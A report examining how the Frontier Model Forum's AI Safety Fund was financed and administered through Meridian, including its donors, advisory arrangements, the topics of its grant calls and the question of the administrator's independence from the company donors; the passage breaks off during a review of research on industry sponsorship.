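# How the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund Selected Grantees Through an Outside Administrator

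## What the AI Safety Fund is and who paid for it

The AI Safety Fund is a pool of more than $10 million for research into the risks of advanced AI systems. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which build such systems, announced it on 25 October 2023 with a handful of philanthropic donors. The money goes to researchers outside the companies, at universities, research institutes and startups, and the donors meant it mainly for new ways of testing whether an AI model is dangerous. They first gave the job of distributing it to a nonprofit, Meridian, which issued the calls for proposals and arranged the review until Meridian closed in 2025.

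The companies acted through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that launched in July 2023, according to Reuters (2023). Its mission is to advance safety research, identify good safety practice, share knowledge with policymakers and academics, and support uses of AI on large social problems. On the day the companies announced the fund, they also named the Forum's first executive director, Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Apart from any worry about independence, there was a practical case for an outside administrator because the Forum was three months old and had only just found someone to run it.

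Independence is a real concern because research on the dangers of advanced AI largely examines faults in products that these four companies make and sell. If the companies could steer money towards friendly researchers or away from awkward questions, the results would be much less useful to everyone else. An outside administrator can prevent this only to the extent that it makes the important decisions itself.

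### The donors and their shares

Two of the philanthropic donors were individuals, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, and two were foundations, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, was an early investor in Anthropic. Both men have had ties to companies that also paid into the fund, which slightly blurs the distinction between company and philanthropic money.

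Some of the $10 million was still uncommitted on launch day. According to a footnote in OpenAI's copy of the joint announcement, *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the Packard Foundation intended to give but had not yet formally committed. OpenAI's copy also includes a line about expecting additional contributions from other partners. Neither the footnote nor that line appears in the Forum's own copy, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

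Packard presumably paid in the end, since the Forum still names it as a donor on its current fund page, *AI Safety Fund*. The page lists no additional partners. The eight donors are the same as in 2023, except that Schmidt Sciences, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, has replaced Schmidt himself, and the sum is still "$10 million+".

How much did each donor give? Neither the announcement nor the Forum's later pages break the sum down. Two of the philanthropic shares have come out by other routes:

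- The McGovern Foundation gave $1 million. It appears in a long list of grants in the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023), which describes the fund as a joint effort of "Google, Microsoft, Philanthropic, and Open AI", presumably meaning Anthropic.
- The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation also gave $1 million, according to Cause IQ's *Meridian Prime*, an entry in a database of nonprofits. The entry marks the grant as money for the AI Safety Fund.

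If the total was exactly $10 million, these two gifts leave $8 million that came from the four companies, Packard and Tallinn together. The companies could have supplied as much as four-fifths of the fund, or much less if Packard and Tallinn gave large amounts. Public information doesn't show how much the companies gave. Their share matters because an administrator who hopes for a second, similar fund has most reason to please whoever paid for most of the first.

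The fund's money passed at least partly through Meridian Prime, an organization formed in 2022 and associated with the Meridian Institute. ("Meridian" on its own refers to both in this report.) Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) names Meridian Prime as the fund's administrator. Tax filings offer a rough check on the fund's total. Meridian Prime received $12.86 million in contributions in its 2024 fiscal year, according to tax-return data on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit filings.

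That figure covers all of Meridian Prime's work. It may include $1 million in general support from the charity Founders Pledge, with no stated connection to the AI Safety Fund. Still, it is consistent with a fund of a little over $10 million. Meridian Prime held $11.2 million in net assets at the end of that year. Of this, $11.1 million carried donor restrictions, meaning that Meridian Prime could spend it only for purposes, or at times, that the donors had specified.

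The AI Safety Fund is small by the standards of large philanthropy. McGovern, one of its donors, made its grant to the fund as part of a $66.4 million round for 148 organizations, and the entire fund is less than a sixth the size of that round. A closer comparison is the Alignment Project, a coalition fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend, which totals £27 million according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

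### The White House pledge

Earlier in 2023, the Forum's members had signed voluntary commitments on AI at the White House, including a pledge to make it easier for third parties to discover and report vulnerabilities in their systems. In the launch announcement, they called the fund "an important part of fulfilling this commitment".

The fund exists because outsiders can't find faults in AI systems unless somebody pays for their time, computing and staff. Outside testers also need access to the system, permission to attack it, and somebody at the company who will take their report seriously. The announcement mentions a new "responsible disclosure process", but as the companies described it, the process lets AI developers share vulnerabilities with one another and gives no role to an academic who finds a flaw.

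The pledge also gives the companies a stake in what the fund supports, because they can cite the fund as evidence that they kept a promise. Since the commitments were voluntary, the companies largely judge for themselves whether that evidence is good enough. Funding rigorous adversarial testing of their own models would fulfil the pledge in substance, but funding useful, unthreatening work on general methods could serve nearly as well in a press release. This doesn't show that the companies wanted the fund to support the less threatening work.

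### The vocabulary of the fund

The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a model that qualified in 2023 may not qualify two years later. The definition also affects independence, because only a few developers, including the fund's company donors, can build frontier models. A grant for research on these models will therefore very often fund the study of a donor's product.

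An evaluation tests what a model can do or how safely it behaves. It can be as simple as a fixed set of scored questions. Red teaming is more adversarial, and the red team changes its approach when the first attempt fails. The Forum defines red teaming as a structured process of probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure.

An uplift study is an experiment that compares people doing a task with AI help and people doing it without. Researchers need this comparison because a model's score on a written hacking exam may not show how much it would help someone attempting a real hack. Morgan State University received a grant for an uplift study of cybersecurity work, and was among the 11 recipients listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* of December 2025.

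The remaining terms describe how money reaches researchers. A call is a published request for proposals that states the topics, who may apply, the budget limits and the selection criteria. Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024), which invited research on AI in cybersecurity, is an example. A solicited grant goes to a researcher whom the funder invited, without an open competition. In staff review, employees of the funding company read the proposals and choose among them. Staff review is the natural comparison for the AI Safety Fund because it is roughly what the companies would have had if they had run the program themselves.

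The companies had promised a call for proposals "within the next few months", but the fund began with a round of solicited grants in April 2024, which the Frontier Model Forum reported in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The open calls followed in November, a little over a year after the launch.

UC Santa Cruz (2024) forwarded two of these calls to its researchers on 5 December, giving the deadline as 20 January 2024, evidently a mistake for 2025. Applications closed in January 2025, according to an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's fund page, also titled *AI Safety Fund*.

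| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2023 | The four companies and their philanthropic partners announce the fund | OpenAI |
| April 2024 | First round of grants, to solicited grantees | Frontier Model Forum |
| November and December 2024 | Open calls, including cybersecurity and biosecurity, circulate among researchers | Meridian Prime; UC Santa Cruz |
| June 2025 | Meridian announces its closure; the Forum then takes over the fund | Frontier Model Forum |
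| 11 December 2025 | The Forum names a second cohort of 11 grantees, with more than $5 million between them | Frontier Model Forum |

### Five decisions in a grant program

A grant program involves at least five decisions: who runs it, which topics it covers, who reviews the proposals, who gets the money, and on what terms. People who ask whether a funder is independent of its donors are usually asking about who gets the money, but a donor who doesn't choose recipients can still shape the research through any of the other four decisions.

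Whoever appoints the administrator also chooses its expertise, contacts and habits. An administrator that knows little about frontier models has to rely on outside experts, many of whom work for the companies that build the models. The companies planned for an advisory committee that included some of their own experts. An administrator also tends to want its contract to continue, so even without instructions, its staff may avoid decisions they think would annoy the funders.

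The choice of topics shapes research before review begins, and less visibly. Reviewers can only choose among the proposals that arrive, and researchers only send proposals that fit the call. If the call asks for technical tests of models, a political scientist who wants to study whether voluntary commitments change how AI companies behave has nothing to apply for, so no reviewer ever rejects her. Narrower limits have the same effect. In its first-round notice of April 2024, for example, the fund restricted its grants to research on deployed versions of models, which excludes whatever a company is still testing in-house. Such rules can have good reasons, but they still limit what outsiders can learn.

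The Frontier Model Forum reports that the second cohort came from more than 100 applicants, so about nine in ten got nothing. At that rate, a slight bias in scoring can substantially change who gets funded, and criteria such as "feasible" or "relevant" leave plenty of room for bias. Apart from any effect on scores, a company employee who reads the proposals learns what outsiders plan to test, perhaps a year before they publish.

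Reviewers often only recommend projects, and someone else approves the awards. A donor who can veto awards has influence even without using the veto, because an administrator may leave out a project if they expect the donor to object. When grants are solicited, there may be very little left to veto, because whoever decides which applicants to invite has already settled the topic and most of the selection. A donor who informally suggests a few names can then have more influence than a reviewer who scores the proposals.

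The terms of the grant also matter. A low budget ceiling can rule out an uplift study, which has to recruit people, but leave plenty for an automated benchmark. A contract might let donors see the results before publication, or pay in instalments that depend on someone being satisfied with progress. Access is in effect another term, because a researcher who tests a closed model needs its developer's continued permission, whatever the grant agreement provides, and in this fund the developer may well be a donor.

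Independence late in this sequence does little to make up for a lack of it early on. If a company writes the call for proposals, reviewers with no ties to any company will choose honestly, but only among the questions the company was willing to have asked. Outsiders can also check the call more easily than the later decisions, because anyone can read it years afterward, while the scores, approvals and contracts usually go unpublished.

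A company that funds research and has its own staff review proposals can keep all five decisions in-house. In the AI Safety Fund, some of these decisions passed to Meridian, but two were at least partly settled before Meridian issued its first call for proposals. The October 2023 launch announcement named Meridian as the administrator and said the fund would focus primarily on evaluations and red teaming.

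## Appointing the administrator and its advisory committee

The AI Safety Fund's administrator, the Meridian Institute, had long experience of getting opposed parties to agree but little visible experience of AI. Five partners founded the institute in Dillon, Colorado, in 1997 to work on conflicts over land, air and water, according to its *About Meridian*. Its founding chair, William Ruckelshaus, had run the US Environmental Protection Agency. The institute later moved into climate, agriculture, health, oceans and technology.

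Meridian described itself as a "nonprofit consultancy" in *Meridian Institute*, its profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist. It also worked as a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and holds money for a project without charitable status. The AI Safety Fund needed an organization like this because it seems to have been a named pool of money rather than a legal entity. When UC Santa Cruz told its researchers about the open calls, it listed Meridian Prime as the funder and the AI Safety Fund as the "opportunity".

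Meridian had worked with groups of donors before. The Ford Foundation's grant record *Meridian Institute* shows $100,000 in 2010 for coordinating a working group of foundations on food and agriculture policy. Agriculture was still a large part of Meridian's work when the AI Safety Fund began. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Meridian Institute* lists about $3.3 million for regenerative agriculture between August 2022 and December 2024.

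Meridian's account of its own history mentions neither AI nor research grant competitions. Meridian may well have had some experience with both in 28 years, but nothing suggests that the donors chose it for its knowledge of either.

It was still a reasonable choice, because four competing companies and four philanthropic donors had to agree on one procedure, and mediators are good at that. But a mediator looks for an outcome that everyone involved can accept, while an independent grantmaker sometimes has to fund a study that one of those involved would hate.

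### Meridian Prime

Meridian Prime, which held the fund's money, was one of three linked organizations. The third, described in Cause IQ's *Meridian Implementation Fund*, was a small lobbying and education body dating from 2007. Cause IQ lists Meridian Prime as that body's subordinate, and Todd Barker headed both.

Meridian Prime had barely operated before the AI Safety Fund. For its 2023 fiscal year, it filed only the short electronic notice that US tax authorities accept from very small nonprofits, and Siviq's data show no contributions before the 2024 fiscal year. Meridian Prime reported paying no salaries in 2024, so the people who ran the fund presumably worked for the Meridian Institute.

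The fund was therefore most of Meridian Prime's business. Impala, a database of nonprofits, also lists the Rockefeller Foundation and the New Tamarind Foundation among Meridian Prime's funders. The fund mattered much less to the Meridian Institute. The institute had revenue of $38.1 million in the 2023 tax year alone, according to Kindora's *Meridian Institute*. Grantable's *Meridian Institute* counts 73 grantmakers that supported the institute between 2021 and 2024, led by the Walton Family Foundation.

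This breadth made it easier for Meridian to stand up to the AI companies, since it could survive without their business. That protection weakened as Meridian ran short of new projects before it closed in 2025.

### What the donors delegated

The launch announcement gave Meridian one task, to "administer the Fund", and didn't define it. Meridian issued the calls and supplied the contract that successful applicants had to sign. Neither the Forum nor Meridian called the administrator "independent" at the launch. The Forum did by April 2024, and an unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund's website uses nearly the same wording.

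According to the Frontier Model Forum's earlier fund page, Meridian Prime administered the fund "independently", but the fund's mission was "aligned with the mandate" of the Forum.

The Forum and Meridian announced Meridian's appointment without explaining who chose it or why. They mentioned no tender or other candidates, and they didn't say whether the philanthropic donors had a say. No one appears to have published the length of the appointment, Meridian's fee, the grounds for dismissing it or, most importantly, who cast the final vote on a grant.

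Meridian Prime's last tax return, in Siviq's copy, gives some indirect evidence. It lists eight voting board members, all independent. Nobody outside the board could elect members or had to approve governance decisions. The vice chair was Christie Todd Whitman, another former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. Each board member gave Meridian Prime about an hour a week, which is enough time to supervise but hardly enough to choose among technical proposals.

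So the companies had no formal control over Meridian Prime as an organization. They could still have had formal control over the fund, because a contract can make a grant or shortlist subject to donors' approval without giving them any power over the administrator's board.

More directly, Meridian Prime answered no on the return when asked whether it kept any fund "for which donors have the right to provide advice" on distributing the money. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* prints the full question, which US nonprofits must answer. If Meridian Prime's answer was accurate and also held for earlier years, the companies had no right to advise on individual grants, though they could still have advised informally.

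However, in the same return Meridian Prime also described its work as including "a donor collaborative fund to further AI safety". In a donor collaborative, funders pool their money and often decide together how to use it. Perhaps the donors agreed on the strategy and left grant decisions to Meridian, which would be consistent with both statements. The return is weak evidence because it covers the year in which Meridian Prime closed and lost key financial staff and access to its financial system.

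### Control through payment and dismissal

A donor who has already handed over all the money can complain about a grant but can't easily stop it. Paying in instalments gives the donor more influence, because the administrator will know when drawing up a shortlist that the next payment could be withheld.

Most of the money seems to have arrived early. At the end of September 2024, seven weeks before it opened its cybersecurity call, Meridian Prime held $10.7 million in cash and reported no outstanding pledges, according to Siviq. Some of the cash may have belonged to other projects, and another $2.5 million in accounts receivable may have included money that donors still owed. Meridian Prime also reported paying no grants that year, although the Forum had announced a first round in April. Either those payments came later or Meridian Prime recorded them under another heading. Still, that much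 cash would be surprising if the donors had been releasing money one grant at a time.

Tax records also show that OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million to Meridian Prime for the "AI Safety Fund", according to Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page that also lists OpenAI's past giving. Kindora files the payment under 2025, but the grants it lists for that year add up to exactly $7,610,333, the total OpenAI reported for calendar 2024, so the payment almost certainly belongs to 2024.

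OpenAI may have given more through its business arm. If it didn't, it gave $1 million, the same as the McGovern Foundation and the Schmidt fund, and at least one of the other five donors must have given more, because eight gifts of $1 million would total only $8 million.

No single donor seems to have supplied half of Meridian Prime's revenue in 2024, though this comes from a ChatGPT-generated summary on Impala and may be wrong. If it is right, any one company had limited financial power over Meridian Prime, while the four companies acting together through the Forum would have had much more.

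Paying early doesn't remove any power donors have to dismiss the administrator. A completed gift generally belongs to the charity that received it, but donors can write an agreement that lets them reclaim unspent money or name a new administrator. The donors' agreements with Meridian Prime aren't public. When Meridian closed, the fund passed to the Forum rather than to another outside nonprofit, which suggests that the companies had some say over who ran it.

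### An advisory committee without names

In the launch announcement, the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory committee to support Meridian's work. It would include independent outside experts, experts from AI companies and people with experience in grantmaking. The Forum didn't say how many seats each group would have, so the companies could have held one seat in ten or half of them.

There appears to be no public record of the committee's members, size, chair, voting rules or rules for recusing members with conflicts of interest. The Forum also didn't specify whether the committee would see individual proposals.

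The Frontier Model Forum mentioned the committee once more, in its April 2024 notice of the first grants, as a source of guidance on further ways to share the funded research, a task that follows selection. Its December 2025 announcement of the second cohort cites a "rigorous review process" but names no committee or reviewers, and its current fund page doesn't mention a committee either. These sources don't show how much the committee contributed to choosing grantees.

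Meridian Prime's November 2024 cybersecurity call contains a leftover heading from another document, a May 2024 draft of the fund's "terms of reference". The draft's title is cut off after "technical" and part of the word "review". Terms of reference normally set out who sits on a body and what it may decide, so Meridian was probably still drafting rules for its technical reviewers in May, a month after the Forum announced the first round.

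The call refers only to "grant evaluators", who may have been the advisory committee, a separate panel or Meridian's own staff. If they were a separate panel, company experts could have sat on the committee without scoring any proposals.

The two launch posts also differ on a second body, an advisory board. The Forum promised a board to guide its own strategy and priorities, but Meridian Institute's post, in almost the same sentence, assigned the board to the AI Safety Fund. Meridian most likely made a mistake in adapting the Forum's text, since its next sentence refers readers to the Forum for news about "new members", which makes more sense for an industry body than for a fund. Still, anyone who relied on Meridian's post would have expected the fund to have a strategy board with a range of perspectives, and no such board seems to have appeared.

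Other organizations have published this kind of information. The advisory board of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, was chaired by Allan Dafoe, who worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. GovAI disclosed his position, stated that its director had the final say on most decisions, and asked staff and affiliates to recuse themselves over moderate or strong conflicts of interest. The *SfPI Conflict of Interest Policy*, from the research funder Science for Progress Initiative, separates review board members, who vote on funding, from advisory committee members, who write reviews when the chairs ask for them. A disclosure like either of these would have answered most of the questions about the AI Safety Fund's committee.

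### Company experts as advisers

At the launch, Meridian Institute planned to work with the Forum and draw on the technical and operational expertise of its member companies. Taken literally, this meant seeking advice from the companies whose influence an outside administrator was supposed to limit. But the plan's stated aims closely follow the Forum's own mission, so Meridian may have been mostly repeating the Forum's publicity.

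There were good reasons to involve company researchers. In late 2023, a few companies had much of the practical knowledge of frontier models. Their researchers might know that a proposed test was too easy to reveal differences between current models, or that a similar experiment had failed in-house for a reason nobody had published. They also knew which dangers they couldn't yet measure. They could warn that a project needed more access than the public version of a model allowed, and perhaps help arrange it.

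Experts who work for these companies won't necessarily side with their employers. Many safety staff at these firms would like outsiders to test the models harder. The companies are also rivals, so a Google employee has little reason to protect a Microsoft product.

However, rivalry among the four companies does not help a proposal that would embarrass all of them. If a researcher wanted to measure how often AI developers fix the faults that outsiders report to them, every company expert on the committee would work for a company that the results could hurt.

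The more common problem probably involves no bad faith. Experts who work on one kind of evaluation will tend to find proposals of that kind sensible and others vague. Feasibility is especially awkward to judge, since a project may be infeasible only because the expert's employer won't grant access to the model. The expert's advice would then be honest, but the company's decision would still have stopped the project.

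Meridian's background makes this worse, because a specialist in water disputes mostly has to trust a company researcher who reports that a proposed attack is already known. A company expert could then get a proposal rejected without having a vote. Meridian could have reduced the risk by asking an academic or someone at a rival company the same question, but whether it did is unknown.

Meridian can therefore fairly be called independent, since the companies didn't own it or appoint its board, but the independence of the advice it relied on is unproven.

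### Seats, votes and instalments

Company experts could have had voting seats on the advisory committee, non-voting seats or none. Voting members have a reason to read every proposal closely, and companies may be more willing to help with research that their own people approved. But voting seats would let a donor's employee help decide whether to pay for tests of the donor's product. Recusal wouldn't easily fix this, because members who stepped out whenever their employer's model came up would miss much of the meeting.

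A committee without company experts is the easiest kind to defend in public. But replacements were hard to find in 2023, because government institutes for testing AI barely existed and many academics who knew the models well had company grants or hoped for better access to the models.

Giving company experts non-voting seats on the advisory committee looks like the best compromise for a fund of this kind, particularly if they answer factual questions in writing and leave the ranking to others. The administrator then gets most of their knowledge and can check the written answers to see whether one company's advisers keep finding the same sort of project infeasible.

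The timing of payment involves a similar trade-off. Money up front lets the administrator make an unpopular grant without worrying about the next transfer, but instalments protect donors if the administrator wastes the money or fails, which is a reasonable worry when it is so new to the field. Donors can get much of that protection by tying instalments to fixed dates and audited accounts, so payment never depends on whether they like the grants.

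The tax data point towards early payment, and nothing public settles the question of votes. Three sets of documents would show what the donors and Meridian actually chose:

- The gift agreements between the donors and Meridian Prime would show the payment schedule, any right to approve grants, and the terms for dismissing the administrator or recovering unspent money.
- The final terms of reference for the advisory committee and the technical reviewers would show who had seats, who voted and when a member had to withdraw.
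- Minutes would show whether people followed those rules. Meridian Prime reported on its tax return that it kept minutes for its board and for committees with power to act on the board's behalf, though a purely advisory committee may not have counted.

The Forum presumably received at least some of these papers when it took over the fund, and it could publish them without naming any unsuccessful applicant.

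## Choosing the research areas and writing the calls

The fund's scope narrowed twice before Meridian Prime published its first open calls in November 2024. In October 2023 the companies dedicated the fund mainly to tests of AI models, and in April 2024 Meridian restricted it to technical research on deployed models. The November calls were for research on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents.

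### From model testing to three broad areas

The companies said in the Frontier Model Forum's launch announcement that the fund would focus primarily on new evaluations and red-teaming techniques for "potentially dangerous capabilities". They argued that this work would raise safety standards and show which controls industry, governments and civil society needed. An editor's note on OpenAI's copy lists only the four companies as publishers. The philanthropic donors' role in setting the focus is unknown.

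Testing was a sensible priority in 2023, since nobody can hold back a dangerous model without a way to tell that it is dangerous. The Forum was also already working on testing. On the day of the launch, it released its first working group update, which covered red teaming and included industry case studies.

Meridian described a wider program in April 2024, in a notice that the Frontier Model Forum published. Future open calls would give priority to technical research in three areas:

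- identifying safety-critical risks from frontier models
- evaluating strategies for addressing those risks
- implementing mitigations

The three areas together cover most of technical AI safety, so the word "technical" probably excluded more people than the choice of areas did. The first round of grants, to invited researchers, funded only evaluations, red teaming and benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks).

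Meridian also used an online form to ask researchers from all disciplines for their views on the agenda. It had seven months to use the replies before the calls came out. There seems to be no public account of what researchers suggested, or of how Meridian got from three broad areas to the subjects of the calls.

### Fifteen topics in three calls

Meridian Prime opened the biosecurity and cybersecurity calls on 18 November 2024 and the call on AI agents on 16 December. The calls list fifteen topics.

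| Call | Topic | Work that Meridian wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Evasion and obfuscation | Benchmarks, red teaming, uplift studies |
| Biosecurity | Biodesign tools | Benchmarks, uplift studies |
| Biosecurity | Research assistant capability | Evaluations |
| Biosecurity | Pathogen acquisition | Benchmarks, uplift studies |
| Biosecurity | Unlearning hazardous information | New protections, with tests |
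| Biosecurity | Tamper resistance for open-weight models | New protections |
| Cybersecurity | AI cyberoffense | Benchmarks, uplift studies |
| Cybersecurity | Uplift studies | Experiments with comparison groups |
| Cybersecurity | Interdisciplinary testing | Evaluations designed with behavioral scientists |
| Cybersecurity | Forecasting | Methods for predicting AI's effect on cyber operations |
| AI agents | Agent governance infrastructure | Identity systems, detection of tampering |
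| AI agents | Oversight and accountability in deployment | Tracking and verification of agents' actions |
| AI agents | Emergent behavior | Methods for detecting and testing unexpected behavior |
| AI agents | Scalable oversight | New ways to supervise AI systems |
| AI agents | Synthetic media authentication | Benchmarks, attacks on watermarks and labels |

By a rough count, nine of the fifteen topics are about measurement, five are about building protections and one is about forecasting. The fund kept its original focus on testing but gave mitigations much more room than the companies had mentioned at the launch.

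Four of the six biosecurity topics concern whether AI could help someone misuse biology. The other two, unlearning and tamper resistance, are protections. Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Tamper resistance is meant to stop people from removing the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change.

In the cybersecurity call, Meridian Prime was most demanding about uplift studies. It wanted participants with realistic backgrounds, and comparisons between AI and other kinds of help, such as ordinary software tools, internet access or an expert coach. Without such comparisons, researchers could credit AI with an advantage that a search engine would also have given. The topic on interdisciplinary testing, which covers attacks that deceive people, such as phishing, is the closest any of the calls came to social science.

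An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Much of the call on agents is about basic accountability, such as whether an organization can tell which agent did what and whether anyone has tampered with an agent. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too fast or too complicated for people to check unaided.

Synthetic media doesn't fit this call very well. The Frontier Model Forum's announcement of the second cohort listed "Synthetic Content" next to agent evaluation, which makes it sound like a larger part of the program than one of five topics.

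Evaluating strategies for addressing risks got the least space of the three areas Meridian had named in April. Only the synthetic media topic is mainly about testing existing protections. These include C2PA, a labeling standard that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support, so on this topic at least, Meridian was offering to fund researchers who might break a standard that donors had backed.

No topic specifically covers whether the safeguards on the companies' own chatbots work, or whether outsiders can reproduce the results of the companies' published safety tests. Meridian didn't forbid such proposals, since it described its topics as examples and welcomed others in the same domain. But applicants tend to propose work on the example topics, particularly when competing for a few grants.

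### The limit to deployed models

Meridian required projects in the cybersecurity and agents calls to focus on "frontier AI models and their deployed versions". This was looser than the limit it set in April 2024, or perhaps just badly phrased.

The biosecurity call has no such condition in its eligibility rules. Meridian accepted work on frontier models, their applications or relevant tools, including biodesign tools. The condition was probably left out because biodesign software is specialized and the Forum's definition of a frontier model covers only general-purpose models, so the standard wording would have excluded one of the call's topics.

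The limit helps protect researchers' independence in one way. They can usually get access to a public model as ordinary customers, so a donor is less able to stop an awkward project by withdrawing access.

Under the April rule, grantees can study a model only after its release, when the company is already selling it. A bad result before release might delay a product or change its safeguards. Companies also use models in-house before releasing them, and may never release some of them. If such a model helps write a company's software or run its experiments, its faults could do harm without any public deployment, and these grantees couldn't study it.

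Research on unlearning and tamper resistance requires altering a model's parameters, and the company donors kept the parameters of their leading models private. Unless a donor made a special arrangement, grantees would have had to do this work on other models, often ones from other companies.

The limit also creates a problem when combined with the 12-month rule in the Forum's definition of a frontier model. The grants came only in November 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), and projects could last a year. A model that a rival overtook in early 2025 would therefore have dropped out of the definition in early 2026, well before a one-year project had to finish. A researcher with an automated benchmark can run it on a newer model, but someone halfway through an uplift study can't easily start again. A sensible administrator would have let the study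 continue, though nothing in the calls guaranteed this.

### How company priorities could enter

The launch announcement is the clearest case of company influence, because the companies used it to set the fund's focus on testing before Meridian had issued any call. Meridian broadened that focus, but it could hardly have spent the money on something else without betraying the donors' trust. The announcement doesn't show that the companies chose testing because it suited them, since they may have thought it was the most urgent need.

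In the biosecurity and cybersecurity calls, the eligibility rule on frontier models links to the definition on the Forum's website, so applicants had to use an industry body's definition. That definition favors the newest and most capable general-purpose models. It leaves out older, cheaper models that many people may still use, as well as narrow systems such as software that screens job applicants. Meridian may only have wanted an existing definition, and there were few to choose from.

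The reading lists are weaker evidence. Meridian listed nine works in the biosecurity call, including one by Anthropic and one by OpenAI. It listed seven in the agents call, including the same Anthropic paper, another OpenAI paper and a paper on AutoGen, Microsoft's agent framework. The cybersecurity call has no reading list. Five of the sixteen entries come from company donors, which is not surprising because these companies publish much of the field's prominent work. The biosecurity list also includes a paper by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that recommends risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools. Meridian would probably have left that paper out if it had been set on promoting the donors' favorite method.

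The overlap with the Forum's own work is harder to dismiss. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* and *AI-Cyber Workstream* describe two programs that draw on member companies' expertise. Both aim for shared views on how attacks might happen, safety evaluations, mitigations and how much risk is too much. Two of Meridian's three calls covered the same two fields and asked for much the same kinds of work.

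These are the companies' priorities as well as the Forum's. The annual report lists six board members, one from each member company, and describes the Forum's main concern as large risks to public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. Every member company has published a framework for managing severe risks that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). These frameworks require companies to decide when a model is capable enough to need further assessment or stronger safeguards, which the Forum acknowledges is difficult. Grants for cyber evaluations could give companies better tools for making that decision, which would improve safety and also serve the donors' interests.

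The two programs ran at the same time. The Forum published a brief on AI for cyber defense the same month Meridian opened the cybersecurity call, and it published a taxonomy of biological safety evaluations in December 2024, while applicants were still writing their biosecurity proposals. Six months later, the Forum announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was paying for its own large uplift study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention. The study compares novices who have an AI model with novices who have only the internet. In the same post, the Forum counted benchmarks paid for by the AI Safety Fund as part of its own support for research.

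The overlap does not establish who influenced whom. Governments had the same concerns, and the Frontier Model Forum's list of publications includes its December 2024 reply to a US government request for information on chemical and biological AI models. Meridian could have chosen biosecurity without any prompting from the companies. The agents call is also weaker evidence of company influence, because the Forum's annual report lists no workstream on agents or synthetic media. Early drafts of the calls, with comments from company staff and outside advisers, would be much stronger evidence than the overlap.

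The Forum's descriptions of the fund moved towards its own mission. In April 2024, Meridian wrote of building models "aligned with human values". By 2025, while Meridian was still the administrator, the Frontier Model Forum described the fund as reducing risks to "public safety and security", the same phrase it uses for its own main concern. According to its current fund page, the Forum now reserves the remaining money for "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent bottlenecks. Since Meridian closed, the Forum has presumably decided what counts as a bottleneck.

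### What the calls left out

Besides undeployed models, the calls left out how AI companies govern themselves and how AI affects jobs. A researcher couldn't easily have used them to study how executives decide to release a model after a worrying test, whether employees can raise concerns safely, or how many jobs are lost to AI. Meridian also listed no topics on copyright, discrimination or people's emotional dependence on chatbots.

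The biosecurity and cybersecurity calls are mostly about malicious people misusing a model, which lets the developer present itself as a defender. The omitted subjects mostly concern the developer's own decisions, or harm its product does when customers use it as intended. This pattern is uncomfortable for a fund with company donors. The agents call is a partial exception, because an agent that behaves unexpectedly is the developer's problem even if no one has misused it.

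The chosen topics posed risks to the companies. Evidence that a donor's model helps novices do dangerous biology would be very bad publicity and might bring in regulators. Meridian also wrote in all three calls that critical views of the funders would not disqualify a proposal. That promise protected only critics who had a technical project on one of the listed subjects.

### Did a small fund have to specialize?

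These gaps may simply reflect the fund's small size. The Forum's annual report puts the fund at $12 million, slightly above the usual figure of "$10 million+". At the $350,000 to $600,000 per project that Meridian planned for biosecurity and cybersecurity, $12 million would pay for 20 to 34 projects before overheads. Other small funders specialize too. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that planned to give about $5 million a year for AI safety, limited its grants to four areas.

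The fund's size explains why Meridian had to limit the topics, but not why it chose those limits. The biosecurity and cybersecurity calls listed ten topics between them, and Meridian initially aimed to fund eight to ten projects, so it wasn't concentrating its money on a few topics. It included both biodesign tools and watermarks, and could also have included a topic on what companies do with the results of safety tests.

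Cost was not the obstacle either. In June 2025, the foundation Good Ventures gave UC Berkeley $3.39 million for a cyberoffense benchmark and spent $12,545 on an AI governance workshop at a machine learning conference, according to its *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*. A workshop is not a research project, but interviews and document analysis are usually cheaper than experiments with hundreds of participants.

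Other arguments for the scope are better. Good Ventures also gave GovAI $2.8 million that month, so governance researchers had at least one large funder that didn't sell AI products. Each additional field would have required reviewers who understood it, which would have been hard for an administrator new to AI. A study of OpenAI's internal governance would also be hard to trust if OpenAI had helped pay for it, even if Meridian had chosen the researcher carefully.

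These are reasonable grounds for leaving company governance to other funders, but neither the companies nor Meridian appears to have given them publicly. The exclusion also began with the companies' own launch announcement, so Meridian's independence does little to justify it.

### Evidence that sponsors shift research agendas

Research on other industries gives some reason to worry about topics even when nobody interferes with the studies themselves. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, searched three databases for empirical work on whether industry sponsors influence the choice of research questions. They found 36 articles:

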